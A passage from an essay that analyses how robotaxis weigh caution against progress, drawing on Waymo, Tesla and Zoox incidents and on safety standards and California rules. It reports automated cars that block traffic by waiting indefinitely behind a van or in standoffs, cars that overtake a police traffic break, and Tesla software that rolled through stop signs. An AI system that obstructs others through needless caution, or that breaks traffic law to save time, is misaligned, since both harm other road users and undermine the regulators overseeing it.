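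The reported facts do not establish which part of the system failed. In the construction closure, the cars may not have recognised the barriers, or may have recognised them and planned a path through a gap. The traffic break is more revealing about inferring intentions. A predictor that expects other drivers to keep their lane, move left or move right can follow a weaving patrol car quite accurately without recognising that everyone should stay behind it, because it can assign probability only to the intentions on its list. A policy that favours progress will then overtake the patrol car if the next lane is open, as it should with any other slow vehicle. Better path forecasts would not prevent this. The car has to recognise what the officers want, and its reward or rules have to give that more weight than the lost time.

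Waymo's cars can also contact a remote worker for information about an unusual scene. In a POMDP, this is an observation with a penalty, since the car may have to slow down or stop while it waits for an answer. On a city street that penalty is usually small. A driver who comes up behind a stopped car at 11 m/s (25 mph) needs about 27 metres to stop, assuming 1.5 seconds to react and braking at 6 m/s², but about 114 metres at 29 m/s (65 mph). Slowing or stopping on a freeway therefore puts the car and others at more risk, which makes it harder for the car to wait for help safely there.

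### Cars that wait for each other

In the same month as the freeway ban, *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) described a video of 23 Waymos lined up behind a van in San Francisco. Herger, a blogger, took the video to show that the van had parked in the lane and that a double solid line kept the Waymos from going around it. This explanation fits a policy that treats a road marking as a hard constraint.

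This kind of blockage is worse when all the cars run the same policy, because if that policy doesn't let them cross the line, all twenty-three stay where they are. If each human driver had a 20% chance of going around the van, on average the fifth driver would be the first to do it, and others would probably follow.

Robotaxis from different companies have another problem, because they share neither a policy nor a convention. In October 2026, pedestrians in Austin filmed a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, blocking each other, and Herger (2026) posted the video in *First Robotaxi Triell*. The street was narrow, with cars parked on both sides, according to *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 快科技. The person filming said the Waymo kept edging forward and would not give way, while the Cybercab repeatedly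 backed up and moved forward without clearing the way. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports another case, in which a Waymo turned into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between it and a second Waymo.

These accounts are based on videos and include no record of what the cars' software was computing. The incidents resemble the merging game, in which two careful drivers can each wait indefinitely for the other. The October standoff was more complicated, because one car tried to yield and that was not enough to end it. With three cars and one free lane, backing up helps only if the other cars then move in the right order, which human drivers settle with a wave.

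快科技 attributes the deadlock to the lack of any way for the companies' cars to negotiate. Radio messages would be one solution, but two cars can also break a tie without them. If each car moves with probability one half at every attempt, exactly one moves half the time, so breaking the tie takes two attempts on average. Both move in a quarter of attempts, which is harmless at walking pace if they can stop. A common rule about which car backs up would be quicker if every company adopted it.

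### Making a car more assertive

Developers can respond to timid cars by making them more assertive, as Waymo told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 it had deliberately done. This is the company's account of its own aims, and the crash figures cannot be used to test it because they combine the years before and after the change.

Tesla lets customers set part of the balance by choosing a driving style in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that requires a human driver to stay ready to take over. In October 2025 Tesla added a style called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the existing Hurry style. NHTSA responded that it was seeking information from Tesla and said the person behind the wheel remained responsible for obeying the law.

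Such a menu of driving styles resembles the research policies that take their reward weights as an input, with the customer choosing the weight on progress. But other drivers share the risk, as they do in a forced merge. Outsiders would need crash and mileage figures for each style to judge the trade-off.

In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their software could let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) when it detected no other road users nearby. Many people drive this way, and Tesla said it knew of no crashes from the feature, but NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, objected because a stop sign requires a stop. It did not have to show that the added risk outweighed the time saved.

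Making Waymo's cars more or less assertive would not have solved their problems of November 2026. A more assertive setting might have moved the cars past the parked van, but it would have made the car at the traffic break even more likely to overtake. A more cautious setting would have had the opposite effects. Because the cars were too cautious in one place and too assertive in another, they were probably well short of the Pareto front, and a better understanding of each scene could have improved both safety and progress.

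### What counts as good driving?

Crash statistics are available only after a car is on the road, so regulators also need a standard it can meet beforehand. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes two mathematical models of a human driver facing a hazard. One, from Japan's car makers, represents a "careful and competent" driver. The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, represents a driver who anticipates a collision and brakes in proportion to the risk.

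Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, compared both models with real drivers in critical situations and found that neither performs like the competent and careful driver it is meant to represent. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, cite an earlier paper on the same comparison, in which the Japanese model generally responded later than human drivers and the Fuzzy Safety Model responded earlier. A car that matches the Japanese model may therefore accept more risk than people do, while one that matches the Fuzzy Safety Model will brake sooner.

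Part of the difficulty is deciding when a hazard begins. The current reference models recognise a lane change from a car's position in its lane. Olleja proposes a definition that also requires a minimum sideways speed, which would help distinguish a driver changing lanes from one wandering.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly calls for safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, but it gives no formula. This standard is higher than the average driver's safety, since the average includes careless drivers. But nobody keeps crash statistics for careful drivers alone, so the comparison will need a model or a judgement about individual situations.

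All of these standards set a minimum for safety. The UN driver models concern collisions, so a car cannot fail the comparison with them by braking too early or leaving too much room. Some written principles would rule out ordinary driving if a developer applied them literally. The international standard ISO 39003, as Fraade-Blanar and colleagues quote it, allows vehicles to change lanes only if there is an empty "slot". A car that followed this rule strictly could get stuck trying to merge into dense traffic.

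Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, four of whom work at Waymo, propose a broader idea of good driving, which they call "Drivership". They distinguish what road users expect others to do, what they think others ought to do, and what drivers could do to improve traffic further. The first two can differ. For example, drivers expect each other to make rolling stops, which the law forbids. Under this idea, good driving mostly means doing what other road users think drivers ought to do, including things with no clear bearing on safety, such as not disrupting other people. Drivership allows for a limit on caution but doesn't define how much delay is too much.

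Ordinary traffic law does contain such a limit, though a vague one. California forbids driving slowly enough to block the normal movement of traffic, unless safety or the law requires it. In England and Wales, prosecutors list unnecessarily slow driving, and braking without good cause, as examples of inconsiderate driving. A "careful and competent" driver would presumably avoid both.

When a robotaxi breaks such a rule, California police have no driver to cite, but they can now cite the company, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The change is part of regulations the state adopted in April 2026, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must also answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials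 can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes.

The two-minute rule sets a precise limit on obstruction, but only in emergencies. For everyday delays, the law gives developers much clearer reasons to be cautious than to make progress. California requires manufacturers to certify that their cars are designed to obey the vehicle code except when breaking it is necessary for safety. The requirement has no similar exception for saving time, so a car that crosses a double solid line to pass a parked van breaks a definite rule. If the car waits behind the van instead, its developer need only argue that waiting was reasonable.
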